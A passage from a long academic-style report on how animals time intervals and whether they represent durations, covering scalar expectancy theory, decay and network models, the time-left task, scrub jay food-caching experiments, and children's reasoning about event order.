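Since the food ends the trial, this schedule shows when an animal starts to respond but not when it would stop. Catania and Seth Roberts therefore mixed in occasional trials in which the signal stays on much longer and no food comes, a method called the peak procedure. On one of these trials, an animal typically waits, responds at a high rate for a while, and stops. Averaged over many trials, the response rate forms a bell-shaped curve that peaks near the usual time of the food.

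The width of the curve grows in proportion to the interval, which psychologists call the scalar property. Suppose a rat's responses have a standard deviation of 6 seconds when the food comes at 30 seconds. We should then expect a standard deviation of 12 seconds when it comes at 60 seconds, and of 60 seconds when it comes at 300. The standard deviation divided by the mean is 0.2 in each case. Starting times also grow in proportion to the interval. For example, animals that start to respond 5 seconds into a 10-second interval may start 12 seconds into a 24-second one (Balcı, 2026, *A multilayer drift‐diffusion broadcast model*).

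The rule holds over a wide range, with some exceptions. Crystal's *Time, Place, and Content* describes an experiment in which Dews tested pigeons on intervals of 30, 300 and 3,000 seconds. When Dews plotted the response rates against the fraction of the interval that had passed, the three sets of data fell on the same line. But when Crystal's rats tracked intervals that changed by two seconds at a time, their starting times departed from a straight line by small but consistent amounts. In the hummingbirds, the standard deviation grew only from about 8 to 11 minutes when the refill time doubled.

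### A counter and a stored count

The best-known explanation is the scalar expectancy theory of the psychologist John Gibbon. The 2026 review *Time in mind* still describes it as the dominant psychological account. It has these steps:

1. A pacemaker in the brain emits pulses at irregular moments but at a steady average rate.
2. When the signal comes on, a switch lets the pulses into an accumulator, which counts them.
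3. When food arrives, the count enters long-term memory.
4. On later trials, the animal retrieves a stored count *N* and compares it with the running count *n*.
5. It responds as long as the difference is small relative to *N*, that is, as long as |*n* − *N*|/*N* is below some threshold.

At five pulses a second, an animal fed at 30 seconds stores a count of about 150. If the threshold is 0.4, the animal starts responding at 90 pulses (18 seconds) and stops at 210 pulses (42 seconds).

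The pacemaker's irregularity cannot explain the scalar property. If pulses arrive independently, the standard deviation of the count is the square root of its mean. A count of 150 would vary by about 12, or 8 per cent, and a count of 15,000 by about 122, or less than 1 per cent. Relative errors should therefore shrink as intervals grow, but Dews's pigeons were no more precise in relative terms at 3,000 seconds than at 30. Gallistel points out in *Can a Decay Process Explain the Timing of Conditioned Responses?* that Gibbon saw this from the beginning. He needed another source of noise, and later versions of the theory place most of it in memory, where each stored count is multiplied by a random factor. If the retrieved count is 180 instead of 150, the animal both starts and stops late. In real trials, late starts do tend to go with late stops.

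In *Computational models of interval timing*, Addyman, French and Thomas (2016) ask what keeps the time and what tells the time in each model. In Gibbon's theory, the pacemaker and accumulator keep the time, and a comparison between the accumulator's running count and a count stored in memory tells the time. Both counts are good candidates for temporal content. The running count could mean that the light has been on for a certain time, and the stored count could mean that food comes a certain time after the light comes on. Each could be wrong, for example if the switch between the pacemaker and accumulator closed late and the accumulator missed some pulses.

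However, the peak procedure provides only weak evidence that animals compare two counts. Balcı describes a model by Luzardo and colleagues in which a single accumulator has one threshold for starting and a higher one for stopping. The model reproduces the main features of the data, even though the accumulator's only output to the rest of the system is whether it has passed a threshold.

Animals also seem to learn to start and to stop separately, whereas Gibbon's comparison should produce both at once. In *It's All a Matter of Time*, McMillan, Spetch and colleagues discuss mice that had learned to press a lever for milk at 30 seconds. On the first day of trials without milk, the mice started at the usual time but didn't stop. They learned to stop over the following days, and individual mice did so quite suddenly. This is a problem for the single comparison but not for temporal content in general,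 because a mouse that knew exactly when the milk usually came might still keep pressing if the milk had always come before.

### Fading traces

Staddon and Higa (1999), in *Time and memory*, explain timing without a pacemaker. In their theory, the signal leaves a memory trace that starts strong and fades. The animal learns to respond when the trace is about as strong as it was when food came on earlier trials.

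The trace fades quickly at first and then more and more slowly, roughly with the logarithm of time. This could explain the scalar property. On a logarithmic scale, the step from 10 to 12 seconds is as large as the step from 100 to 120, so constant noise in the trace would cause errors in proportion to the interval. Logarithmic fading also fits experiments in which rats learn one response to a 1-second tone and another to a 4-second tone, and then treat 2 seconds, rather than 2.5, as the midpoint. But an animal with a linear clock would do the same if it compared durations by their ratios, since 2 is to 1 as 4 is to 2.

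Gallistel objects that a fading trace does not stay logarithmic for long, because it eventually runs out, while a logarithm keeps changing indefinitely. With the decay rates that Staddon and Higa assumed, the trace falls to about 18 per cent of its initial strength after 30 seconds and 3 per cent after 300. It has practically disappeared after 1,000 seconds, but Dews's pigeons could still time intervals of 3,000 seconds.

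A set of traces with a wider range of decay rates might avoid this problem. Howard's *Memory for time* reviews recordings of neurons whose responses to an event decay at different rates, and argues that a population of them keeps a record of the past at many time scales. Researchers have found such signals in the cerebellum and the entorhinal cortex, but *Control Principles of Neural Dynamics Revealed by the Neurobiology of Timing* (Stine and Jazayeri, 2025) cautions that nobody has established that animals use them in timing tasks.

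In this theory, only the trace's strength could represent a duration. It varies with elapsed time, but it may only trigger a response, as a light of a particular brightness might. The animal has to learn to respond at a particular strength, but it doesn't have to learn that food comes after 30 seconds.

### Behaviour as the clock

While they wait for food, animals often do other things, such as grooming or pacing. Killeen and Fetterman proposed in 1988 that these activities are part of the clock. In their theory, a pacemaker moves the animal from one behavioural state to the next, and the state it is in when food arrives becomes a cue for responding. Neighbouring states also become cues, though weaker ones, which produces the bell-shaped curve.

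The pacemaker in this theory runs faster when food comes more often. Suppose food usually comes in the 25th state. Each state then lasts 1.2 seconds on average if the interval is 30 seconds, and 2.4 seconds if it is 60. With *k* independent random steps, the standard deviation of the total time is 1/√*k* of its mean, so with 25 steps it is 20 per cent of the mean at any pacemaker speed. Errors therefore grow in proportion to the interval, even with no noise in memory.

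The 25th state comes after 30 seconds in one experiment and after 60 in another, so it does not mean that 30 seconds have passed. If it has any temporal content, that content is something like "the usual wait is over" or "this is about when food comes". The theory does not require even that, since the explanation works equally well if the animal has only learned to press the lever when it is doing a certain thing.

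McMillan and colleagues note that researchers have had little success finding the fixed sequences of behaviour that the theory predicts. Machado's later version, in which the signal activates a series of overlapping states, avoids this difficulty because the states need not be visible in the animal's behaviour. Each state acquires its own link to the response, and this link strengthens with food and weakens without it. That may also explain the mice that kept pressing. On ordinary trials the milk arrived before they reached the later states, so they could not learn that pressing in those states was useless.

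### Changing patterns in a network

The neuroscientist Dean Buonomano and his colleagues have argued that the brain may not need a special clock. A signal starts activity in a network of neurons, and that activity passes through a series of patterns. If each moment has its own pattern, a neuron that receives input from the network can learn to fire at the pattern that was present when food came. Stine and Jazayeri explain that the network must not return to the same pattern at a different time, or the neuron would fire at both times.

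Stine and Jazayeri describe an experiment in which monkeys saw a red or blue cue and had to wait 800 milliseconds after a red one or 1,500 after a blue one. Neurons in the frontal cortex went through the same changes in activity after both cues, but more slowly when the wait was longer. Neurons in the thalamus that send signals to this area kept up a steady level of activity that depended on the colour of the cue, and this level appears to set the speed of the changes in the cortex.

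In such a network, the present pattern of activity might represent how much of the interval has passed, and the steady input from the thalamus might represent how long the monkey has to wait. But we can describe that input equally well as an instruction to run fast or slowly, just as the position of an accelerator pedal determines when a car arrives without representing the length of the journey.

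### Setting a speed

Current models increasingly treat learning an interval as setting a speed. *Integrator dynamics in the cortico-basal ganglia loop for flexible motor timing*, for example, proposes that the timer is activity in the frontal cortex and striatum that climbs towards a threshold before a movement, more steeply when the movement comes sooner. Balcı's model is similar but uses many clocks. In one version, 20 noisy accumulators climb towards the same threshold *z* at an average speed of *z*/*T*, where *T* is the usual time of the food. They reach it at different moments around *T*, and each arrival adds to a store that steadily leaks. The animal starts responding when enough arrivals have raised the store above a second threshold and stops when the store drains back below it, without comparing the present time with a remembered one.

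In the model, an animal trained at 10 seconds differs from one trained at 24 only in the speed of the process (the store's leak rate depends on that speed too). The speed carries information about the interval, so an account like Viera's might count it as a representation, but nothing in the model uses the speed as a quantity. The model is a tuned timer like the hummingbird with an adjustable threshold, except that learning changes how fast the process moves instead of how far it has to go.

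The brain may also use different processes for different tasks. *The geometry of cognition* (2026) reviews recordings in which the size of an oscillation across a population of neurons varied with the interval the animal produced, and concludes that time is not encoded by "a single clock-like variable". This complicates the test proposed by Kaufmann and Viera, who look for one timing process with many uses. A brain that builds a new timer for each task could perform every task well and still fail the test, unless the timers' outputs share a common form.

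### Arithmetic with durations

Gallistel argues that animals represent the intervals they time because they then use them in calculations. He holds that the brain combines durations with other quantities by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing them, and by judging which of two quantities is larger. To divide by a duration, the brain needs it as a quantity and not just as a cue that sets off a response. Montemayor develops this into a philosophical account in *Minding Time* (2013). He argues that the outputs of an animal's interval clock are genuine representations because they can be accurate or inaccurate and because the animal can combine them with other representations, such as those of places.

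Gallistel's best-known example of division comes from conditioning. Animals learn faster that a tone predicts food if the tone is short compared with the wait between trials. Gallistel and Gibbon proposed in 2000 that this happens because animals calculate the rate at which food comes. If a 10-second tone always ends with food and the wait between tones is 100 seconds, food comes once every 10 seconds during the tone but only once every 110 seconds overall, so the tone raises the rate elevenfold. With a wait of 20 seconds, it raises the rate only threefold, so the animal should take longer to learn.

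Marshall and Kirkpatrick (2015), in *Everywhere and Everything*, suggest that a simpler mechanism might explain why the ratio of the wait to the tone matters, the same one that makes animals respond faster during short intervals than during long ones. Marshall and Kirkpatrick add that the absolute lengths of the tone and the wait also affect learning, which a theory based purely on ratios wouldn't predict. A trace that grows with each feeding and decays over time can also track the rate of feeding without any division.

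*Reward-reset interval timing drives patch foraging decisions through neural state transitions* reports that animals seemed to decide when to leave a patch of food by timing from the last reward, rather than by comparing rates of reward as in the research that Pan and Carruthers cite. The number of striatal neurons that had changed their activity reset at each reward and then rose steadily, and the speed of the rise predicted when the animal would leave. Rewards elsewhere and the time already spent in the patch both affected that speed. A timer with an adjustable speed would therefore be enough to make an animal respond to rates of reward without comparing them.

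### The time-left procedure

Gibbon and Russell Church designed a task in 1981 that seems to require subtraction. An animal chooses between two sides. On the comparison side, food comes *C* seconds after the trial starts. On the standard side, food always comes *S* seconds after the animal chooses. If *C* is 60 and *S* is 30, the standard side is better at the start because the wait is 30 seconds instead of 60. After *t* seconds, the comparison side has 60 − *t* seconds left, so the animal should switch to it once *t* passes 30. In general, it should switch after *C* − *S* seconds.

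The procedure also tested whether animals measure time logarithmically. Subtracting logarithms is equivalent to dividing the original numbers, so an animal that subtracted log *t* from log *C* and compared the result with log *S* would switch when *t* reached *C*/*S*. Doubling both intervals, to 120 and 60 seconds, would leave this ratio and the switching time unchanged. If the brain's measure of time is instead proportional to real time, the switch should move from 30 seconds to 60. Gallistel reports that the switching time increases linearly with the intervals, and calls this fatal to the idea that the animal subtracts logarithms.

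Staddon and Higa reply that an animal may encode time on a curved scale but still correct for the curve when choosing between delays. Gallistel answers that behaviour can reveal a quantity's form only at the point where the brain combines it with another quantity. If the quantity is proportional to time at that point, he sees no reason to treat some other version of it as the real one.

But the result counts against logarithms only if the animal subtracts in the first place. Cerutti and Staddon (2004), in *Immediacy Versus Anticipated Delay in the Time-Left Experiment*, challenge that assumption, which they call the cognitive hypothesis. They propose instead that the animal goes by how soon food has followed each choice at that point in the trial. Forty seconds into a trial with the intervals above, food has followed the comparison choice after 20 seconds and the standard choice after 30.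 The animal needs a timing process to tell this point from an earlier one, but it doesn't need to subtract 40 from 60, because it has already experienced the 20-second delay. An animal that learned this way would also switch at *C* − *S*, on any scale of time that let it tell the moments apart.

A second version of the task looks harder to explain without calculation. The delay on the standard side is sometimes 15 seconds and sometimes 240, and the animal can't know which it will get. Animals switch when the comparison side has about 30 seconds left, which is close to the harmonic mean of the two delays and far below their ordinary average of 127.5 seconds. Their switching times vary just as they do when the standard is always 30 seconds. The animal has never experienced a delay of about 30 seconds on the standard side, so Gallistel concludes that it computes an expected delay.

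The associative explanation, however, also predicts the harmonic mean. If each reward pulls the strength of a choice towards one divided by the delay, quick food counts for much more than slow food. With delays of 15 and 240 seconds, the strength will settle around the average of 1/15 and 1/240, which is about 0.035. A constant delay of 28 seconds, the harmonic mean, would produce the same strength, so the animal treats the mixture like a 28-second delay without having computed that figure. The switching times may vary equally in both versions because the noise lies in how well the animal keeps track of the trial, which is the same in each.

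Training on the two sides separately would not completely rule out this explanation. A pigeon that had only ever waited the full 60 seconds would still have passed through the fortieth second many times, each time with food 20 seconds away, and that moment could have acquired a strength of its own. The evidence for subtraction or addition would be more convincing if the animal had to combine intervals it had learned on separate occasions to predict an event at a moment when it had never experienced one.

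## Scrub jays that avoid food gone bad

Western scrub jays hide surplus food and dig it up hours or days later, so they may have to combine what they learned on separate occasions. The nuts and seeds they hide keep well, but the insects rot. Clayton, Emery and Dickinson point out in *The Prospective Cognition of Food Caching and Recovery by Western Scrub-Jays* that the jays live in California's Central Valley, where temperatures can exceed 40°C and insects rot at different speeds depending on the weather. No single inborn delay before recovering food would suit every month of the year, so a jay would benefit from learning how long its food keeps and revising what it has learned.

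### Worms and peanuts

Clayton and Dickinson (1998), in *Episodic-like memory during cache recovery by scrub jays*, tested whether the birds keep track of how long ago they hid their food. They used hand-raised adults so that they could control what each bird knew about rotting food. The jays ate peanuts but preferred wax worms, which are moth larvae. The birds hid the food in ice-cube trays filled with sand. Clayton and Dickinson built a different Lego frame around each tray so that a bird could tell it from every tray it had used before.

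In each trial, a jay spent 15 minutes hiding one of the foods in one half of a tray, while a clear cover blocked the other half. After 120 hours it hid the other food in the other half, and four hours later it could search both halves. The worms had therefore been in the tray for four hours if the jay hid them second, and for 124 hours if it hid them first.

The groups had learned different things about old worms. The Degrade group had found them rotten. The Replenish group never learned that worms rot, because the experimenters had swapped the old worms for fresh ones before the birds came back. The Pilfer group had found the old worms missing, as if another animal had stolen them. For the final tests, Clayton and Dickinson removed all the food and replaced the sand, so the birds had only memory to guide them.

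| Group | Old worms in training | Searched worm side first after 4 hours | Searched worm side first after 124 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degrade | Rotten | 80% | 0% |
| Replenish | Fresh | 100% | 100% |
| Pilfer | Missing | 100% | 71% |

The total number of searches followed a similar pattern. After 124 hours, the Degrade group searched more on the peanut side, the Replenish group searched more on the worm side, and the Pilfer group had no significant preference. The samples were small. Six of the 23 birds failed to hide both foods during the tests, which left five in the Degrade group.

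The design rules out some simple explanations. *Time in mind* notes that the two delays differ by exactly five days, so the birds searched at the same time of day after both, and a daily clock alone could not tell the delays apart. The birds also could not go by how familiar the tray looked, because both foods were in the same tray.

Clayton and Dickinson concluded that the jays remembered what they had hidden, where, and when. They called this "episodic-like" memory. Episodic memory is memory of particular past events, and many psychologists think it involves a feeling of reliving the event, which the birds' behaviour could not reveal. The "when" matters most to the argument. *Episodic memory in animals?* points out that a rat can learn to press one lever for water and another for food, and so connect a what with a where, without remembering any event.

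### A model of the present

Hoerl and McCormack explain the jays' choices without assuming that the birds remember when anything happened. Their explanation uses temporal updating, in which an animal keeps a model of its surroundings as they are now, which can include places and objects that are out of sight. When the animal learns of a change, it overwrites the old information and keeps no record that things used to be different. It can still draw inferences from the model. For example, a rat that discovers that the shortest path through a maze is closed can work out which remaining path is shortest, without remembering that the closed path used to be open.

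Temporal reasoning uses a model that also includes other times. It lets people think about a particular day that will never recur, put events in order, and think of them as past, present or future. Hoerl and McCormack believe that adults have both systems and that children acquire temporal reasoning by about age five, probably by talking about the past and the future. They doubt that animals would have any use for it. A jay needs to know what is under the sand now, whereas people need to think about particular past times to hold someone to yesterday's promise or to regret a choice.

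There is good evidence that jays know this. In an experiment that Clayton and colleagues describe, each jay hid three peanuts in one half of each of two trays, and three pieces of dog food in the other half of each. Three hours later it dug up the peanuts from the first tray and the dog food from the second. The experimenters then fed it dog food, which made it want dog food less. After that, the jays searched mostly in the half of the second tray that should still have held peanuts. If each encounter with a peanut had only strengthened a link between the tray and peanuts, they should have preferred the first tray, where they had handled peanuts six times rather than three.

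Hoerl and McCormack add an interval timer to explain why the Degrade group avoided old worms. When a jay buries worms, its model gains the information "edible worms here" and a timer starts. When the timer runs out, that information disappears. The jay then searches for peanuts because, in its model, there are no edible worms in the tray. In their account, the caches are like the stew jars with fading labels, whereas Clayton and Dickinson's explanation gives each cache something more like a date.

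Keven, in a comparison that Hoerl and McCormack discuss, notes that people can remember where their keys are without remembering putting them down. Hoerl and McCormack imagine someone who photographs the keys on the table and later uses the photograph to find them. The photograph records a past moment, but this person uses it only to represent where the keys are. A jay's memory of a cache could likewise come from a past event without being about that event.

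### What a memory of the event would add

Even if the jay remembers burying the worms, that memory alone would not be enough for it to decide what to do, as with the dog that buried a bone. The jay would also need to know how long ago it buried the worms and how long worms keep, and to infer that the worms are no longer edible. This conclusion is the same information about the present that Hoerl and McCormack's explanation uses.

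Both explanations also need a process that keeps time for days. Counting daily cycles would be enough. The jay would not have to time 124 hours continuously, which might seem unlikely because laboratory studies of interval timing mostly concern seconds or minutes. Under either explanation, the jay must also distinguish the ages of different caches, since it hides food on many occasions.

Boyle and Brown (2024), in *Episodic Memory in Animals*, discuss computer models by Brea and colleagues that show how this might work. Some combine associative learning with mechanisms that track the "age" of each memory, and Brea and colleagues compare these with a model that replays past caching events. A memory can have an age without representing it. But if other parts of the system can read the age and use it for several purposes, the age might count as a representation of time.

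### Why ordinary forgetting is not enough

A timer that removes information differs from ordinary forgetting, in which a memory fades whether or not the thing remembered has changed. The Replenish birds also hid worms and waited 124 hours, but they still went to the worm side first. They searched there less often than after four hours, which may reflect some ordinary forgetting. The Degrade birds gave up on the worms because they had learned that worms rot.

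De Kort and colleagues used food that improved with age to test whether jays learn to forget foods that spoil. According to *Why might animals remember?*, jays can learn to leave wax worms alone after a short interval and search for them after a long one, so they can't have forgotten where the worms were in the meantime. The timer in Hoerl and McCormack's account must therefore be able to do more than delete information. It could change "worms here, not worth digging up" to "good worms here". This still updates a model of the present, but it means that the jay keeps track of the worms even while it has no use for them.

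A recent replication provides weaker evidence. Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke (2025), in *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays*, gave the birds four trays instead of two. Each jay hid worms in one tray and pine nuts in another, one straight after the other, and could not use the other two trays. It returned after 4 or 76 hours. After the long delay, jays that have forgotten where the worms are should spread their searches over all the trays, while jays that know the worms are bad should go to the nuts.

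Only four of the 11 birds completed both tests. After four hours, all four went first to the worm tray. After 76 hours, one went first to the nuts, one to the worms, and two to trays where they had hidden nothing, which looks more like forgetting than a switch to nuts. Over the whole session, the birds searched the worm tray most after the short delay and the nut tray most after the long one, but this difference was not statistically significant.

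The spots the birds searched fit the idea of a switch better. In the worm tray, the share of searches in compartments where the bird had hidden food fell from 54 per cent after the short delay to 24 per cent after the long one. In the nut tray, it rose from 40 to 59 per cent. Forgetting would not make the birds more accurate about nuts. But this pattern also fell just short of significance. Worsfold and colleagues think their data support the earlier findings, but with so few birds, the data add little. The Replenish group remains the better evidence against ordinary forgetting.

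### The learned setting

Hoerl and McCormack's timer has to run for about the right length of time, and the jay has to learn that length. The Degrade and Replenish birds belonged to the same species and buried the same food, so something in the Degrade birds must have changed when they found rotten worms. The change could be in the timer's setting, the point at which it runs out. That setting corresponds to how long worms keep, so the explanation may involve a duration after all.

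There is a good case that it has. A setting can be wrong. If it is too long, the jay digs up rotten worms, and if it is too short, the jay passes over good ones. Jays can also learn different settings for foods that rot at different speeds. A belief about how long worms keep would work in much the same way.

But suppose the household with the fading labels finds that its stew often goes bad while the labels are still legible. It thins the ink, batch by batch, until the labels fade at the right time. The thickness of the ink now corresponds to five days, and it can still be wrong by being too thick or too thin. But nobody in the kitchen uses it to measure days, and it only determines when the label disappears. On this view, the jay's setting belongs to the functional role of "edible worms here", because it determines how long that state lasts.

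Hoerl and McCormack give a general reason for taking this view. An animal can use a map of space to decide where to go, but it cannot choose to go to another time, so it can use information about time only to have the right representations at the right moments. They therefore see little point in saying that the animal has a map of time. The argument works well against maps of time, but representing a duration requires much less than having a map. Someone could know that crickets stay fresh for two days without being able to place any event in the past.

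The 1998 experiment cannot show whether the setting represents a duration. It used only two delays, so any setting between 4 and 124 hours would have produced the same choices. The birds might also have learned only to tell recent caches from old ones. Better evidence comes from what jays do when they learn a food's shelf life only after burying it.

### News that arrives after caching

Clayton, Yu and Dickinson published such an experiment in 2003. Their jays had learned that buried crickets are still good after one day but bad after four. At delays in between, the jays at first treated the crickets as good. In the crucial tests, jays that had already hidden crickets and nuts in one tray discovered that crickets from another tray had rotted sooner than expected. When they got the first tray back, they searched for the nuts. They still searched for crickets they had buried recently, so they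 had not lost interest in crickets altogether.

Whether a timer can explain this depends on how it works. Suppose that a jay expects crickets to keep for four days and buries some at noon on Monday. At noon on Wednesday it finds, in another tray, that crickets of the same age are already rotten. Here is what three kinds of timer would do with Monday's crickets:

| Kind of timer | What the discovery changes | When "good crickets here" disappears |
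|---|---|---|
| A countdown set to four days at burial | Only countdowns that start later | Friday noon |
| A process that climbs to a fixed limit at an adjustable speed | The speed from now on | Thursday noon |
| A measure of time since burial, with one adjustable limit for all crickets | The limit | Wednesday noon |

The climbing timer is late because it has covered only half the distance by Wednesday and, even if its speed then doubles, needs another day to cover the rest. The third kind has measured time since burial the same way all along, so lowering the limit from four days to two takes effect at once. It would also keep crickets buried on Tuesday in the jay's model until Thursday, which fits the birds' continued interest in recent caches.

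The experiment therefore rules out a simple countdown set at burial. It also counts against a timer with an adjustable speed, unless the birds had enough time after the discovery for the faster timer to run out. This result bears on many current models of interval timing, which treat learning an interval as setting a speed. In jays, the time since burial and the shelf life of crickets seem to have to be separate, so that a change in one can affect caches already in the ground.

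The same is true of the stew. Switching to thinner ink doesn't change the labels already on the shelf. But if the household throws out any jar whose label is paler than a grey reference card, it can switch to a darker card when it learns that the stew spoils sooner than expected. The fading ink is then almost a clock, although the household can use it only to sort the jars into good and bad.

*Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* lists three requirements that researchers have proposed for episodic-like memory. The memory must include what, where and when; these must form a single representation; and the information must be flexible, meaning that its form does not determine how the animal will use it. This flexibility is close to what this report has called readout. The 2003 experiment shows some of it, because the jays combined what they remembered about a cache with a fact they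 learned later.

Even so, the result can be explained without a stored duration. A jay could link the states of its timers with good or rotten food, as Hoerl and McCormack suggest hummingbirds do with full and empty flowers. When it digs up rotten crickets, it would link the present state of their timer with "rotten". If the timer for the crickets in the first tray is in a similar state, the jay would then represent those crickets as rotten too. The timer for a recent cache is in a different state, so the new link would not change how the jay represents that food.

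This explanation works only if timers for different caches have the same kind of states, so that what the jay learns from one cache applies to another. But it involves no comparison between a measured time and a stored one, and the timer's states could still be mere cues. So the experiment shows that the jays' timing is more flexible than a shelf life fixed at burial, but it does not prove that anything in a jay represents two days.

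The case would be stronger if jays used the same information for a second purpose. Suppose jays learned, with nuts only, that one tray always comes back after a day and another after five days, and then learned elsewhere that a new food keeps for three days. If they put the new food in the one-day tray at the first opportunity, they would have combined two durations they had learned separately, since they could not have learned from experience that this tray was a good place for that food.

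*No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)* reports that jays hid food about equally in trays that came back after 1, 25 and 49 hours, and did not favour shorter delays in a second experiment either. The jays might not represent these delays, or they might represent them but not care about them. Jays have such a strong urge to hide food that they sometimes hide stones, so a fairer test would use delays that affected the food.

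### "When" and "how long ago"

Even if jays represent how long ago they buried their food, they may not represent when they buried it. Researchers tried to separate these possibilities in two sets of experiments with rats. In the first, published in 2008, William Roberts and colleagues found that rats could use how long ago something happened but not when it happened. The rats found a favourite food in a maze and came back later, when the food had sometimes reappeared. For one group, only the time of day of the first visit predicted whether the food would be back. For another, only the delay between visits did, and for a third, both did.

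Zhou and Crystal got a different result in 2009. They kept the delay constant, so it could not guide the rats. Some chocolate would return or not depending on when the rats had first found it, in the morning or in the afternoon. The rats went back to the place more often when the chocolate was due to return. Zhou and Crystal argued from further tests that the rats used the hour of the first meal, not just the hour of the second visit.

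If so, the rats' choice depended on the phase of their clock at an earlier meal, whereas the mice in the three-armed maze only had to respond to the phase at the time of the choice. But the rats did not need to store the earlier phase. A rat that found chocolate at the hour after which it returns could have remembered "good place for chocolate" until the second visit, and a rat that found it at the other hour could have remembered "nothing more here". In either case, the rat could have forgotten the hour.

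A stored hour would also be a phase of the day, not a date. Temporal updating is therefore consistent with both results. Roberts's rats needed a process that tracked the delay, and Zhou and Crystal's needed one sensitive to the time of day. Neither experiment required a rat to think of the meal as an event at a particular time in the past.

### Pan and Carruthers's objection

Pan and Carruthers think that explanations like these make well-established findings mysterious. Their examples are hummingbirds that learn refill times and animals that respond to rates of feeding. The jays seem to pose the same problem, because their timers have to match the shelf lives of different foods.

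Hoerl and McCormack reply that this confuses two questions. The first, which they call the mechanism question, is how an animal comes to have the right state at the right time. Their answer for the jay is that a timer determines how long the state "edible worms here" lasts. The second, the sensitivity question, is how the timer came to match the time worms stay edible. Their answer is that the jay dug up worms that had been buried for different lengths of time and found some of them rotten. As with the hummingbirds, any rival account also has to answer the second question.

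They are right about the sensitivity question, but the 2003 experiment makes the mechanism question harder for them than their reply suggests. Beliefs about shelf life would easily explain why finding rotten crickets in one tray changes what jays do at another. The jays would revise a belief about crickets and apply it to each cache according to its age. A defender of temporal updating has to add either a shared limit or timer states that mean the same thing for every cache. Neither is far-fetched, but each makes the timer more like something that measures how long food has been in the ground.

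Hoerl and McCormack could accept this without giving up their theory. They allow that, if we define representation broadly enough, a system that processes durations represents them in a narrow sense. It treats duration as a property that a stimulus can have more or less of, as a light can be more or less bright. But they deny that an animal can think of a duration as the time between two moments, since its model of the world does not include other moments. They think a proper concept of duration requires this ability.

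The narrow sense is still enough for temporal content as this report defines it, if the state can be accurate or inaccurate about how long something lasts. Peacocke would ask for more, but on this definition a jay could represent that crickets stay fresh for two days without remembering the day it buried them. Pan and Carruthers would then be right that the bird represents time, and Hoerl and McCormack would be right that it can't think about the past.

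## Learning about events in the wrong order

Almost every result so far can be explained either with or without states about time. Hoerl and McCormack describe a situation in which animals with such states should behave differently from animals without them. They argue that an animal that only updates a model of the present will make mistakes when it learns about changes in a different order from the one they happened in. They call this the "signature limit" of temporal updating.

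### How overwriting goes wrong

Suppose Ann moves the car keys from a hook to a drawer at nine o'clock, and Ben moves them from the drawer to a coat pocket at ten. Carla, who has been out all morning, comes home and hears first from Ben and then from Ann what each of them did and when. She might just overwrite the keys' old location after each report, or she might also keep the time of the latest move she knows about.

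| What Carla hears | If she only overwrites | If she keeps the time of the latest move |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Hook | Hook |
| Ben put the keys in the coat at ten | Coat | Coat, since ten |
| Ann put the keys in the drawer at nine | Drawer | Coat, since ten |

Overwriting leaves Carla with a false model, although Ann and Ben both told her the truth. If she had met Ann first, even overwriting would have given her the right answer. To avoid the mistake, she only needs to store the time of one move, not a full history of the keys, and compare it with the time in each new report. That stored time can be accurate or inaccurate, and Carla uses it in a comparison, so it is hard to deny that it has temporal content.

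The order of the news matters here only because Ben's move undid Ann's. If Ann had moved the keys and Ben the umbrella, Carla could have heard about the moves in either order. Repetition would also spoil the test, because after enough mornings like this one Carla might learn to trust Ben over Ann without considering when either of them acted.

### Finding the hairbrush

Povinelli, Landry and colleagues (1999) ran a test like this with children, reported in *Development of young children's understanding that the recent past is causally bound to the present*. The children played two games in a row. During the first, an experimenter secretly put a toy in a box behind the child, and during the second, the experimenter moved it to another box. The children then watched videos of both games, but half the time they saw the second game first. Children under five could not use the order of the games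 to work out where the toy was, even when the experimenters prompted them to think about it.

Since young children may not understand videos well, McCormack and Hoerl used a mechanical box in *Children's reasoning about the causal significance of the temporal order of events* (2005). One button dropped a toy car into the box's window and the other dropped a marble, and each new toy replaced the one before. The children learned that one of two dolls always went first. Each doll then pressed a button behind a screen, and the children saw which doll was standing by which button, but not what was in the window. Four-year-olds could not work out which toy was there, while five-year-olds succeeded in one version. However, the children also had to remember which button produced which toy, which may have been too much for the younger ones.

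McCormack and Hoerl (2007), in *Young children's reasoning about the order of past events*, removed most of this burden. They used a doll's house whose bathroom had a red cupboard and a blue one. The main version went like this:

1. Two dolls, John and Peter, wash their hands, play with a train and ride a rocking horse. John always goes first, and the experimenter points this out.
2. The dolls go into the bathroom and the experimenter closes the door. She tells the child that John brushes his hair and puts the brush in one of the cupboards, and that Peter then takes it out, uses it and puts it in the other.
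3. The dolls come out, and the child says which of them brushed his hair first and which last.
4. The experimenter puts a photograph face down beside each doll and turns both over at once. Each photograph shows the cupboard in which that doll put the brush.
5. The child says where the brush is now.

She turned the photographs over together because a child who learned about one cupboard after the other might simply have overwritten the first location with the second. Each child did the task only once, so none of them could learn the answer by practice.

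| Version | Age | Number of children | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolls go into the bathroom together | 5 | 27 | 81% |
| Dolls go into the bathroom together | 4 | 29 | 62% |
| Dolls go in one at a time | 4 | 28 | 54% |
| Dolls stand by the real cupboards, without photographs | 4 | 26 | 50% |
| Child watches the dolls move the brush | 3 | 17 | 94% |

The gap between 62 and 81 per cent in the version that both age groups tried could be luck, but across all three versions only 46 of the 83 four-year-olds chose correctly, close to the half expected from guessing. The three-year-olds did so well because they could follow the brush from cupboard to cupboard and remember where it ended up.

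*The development of reasoning about the temporal and causal relations*, by another team, reports a similar pattern in 160 children. Six-year-olds mastered a search task of this kind and four-year-olds showed limited competence, though both groups solved a closely matched task that did not depend on order. This control matters because children can fail tests about time for other reasons. Maheshwari and Barner (2026) point out that many tests of words such as "yesterday" also require hypothetical reasoning, which young children find difficult.

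Every four-year-old in McCormack and Hoerl's main version correctly said which doll had brushed his hair first and which last. Some may only have learned to attach the word "first" to John, but it is more natural to think that they knew the order and didn't use it to find the brush. If so, a creature can represent order and still fail this test. Hoerl and McCormack can accept this, since they place children of this age between temporal updating and temporal reasoning, able to represent sequences of events but not yet to think of times separately from the events that fill them. The test therefore shows whether someone can draw conclusions from the order of events, which takes more than having temporal content.

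### Rats that combine two intervals

The animals in the time-left experiments could have learned the right choice from experience, so the experiments did not show that animals subtract one interval from another. The psychologist Ralph Miller and his colleagues have tested whether rats can combine intervals they learned separately. They think that when an animal learns that two events go together, it also stores their order and the interval between them. They call this memory a temporal map and think animals can join two maps that share an event.

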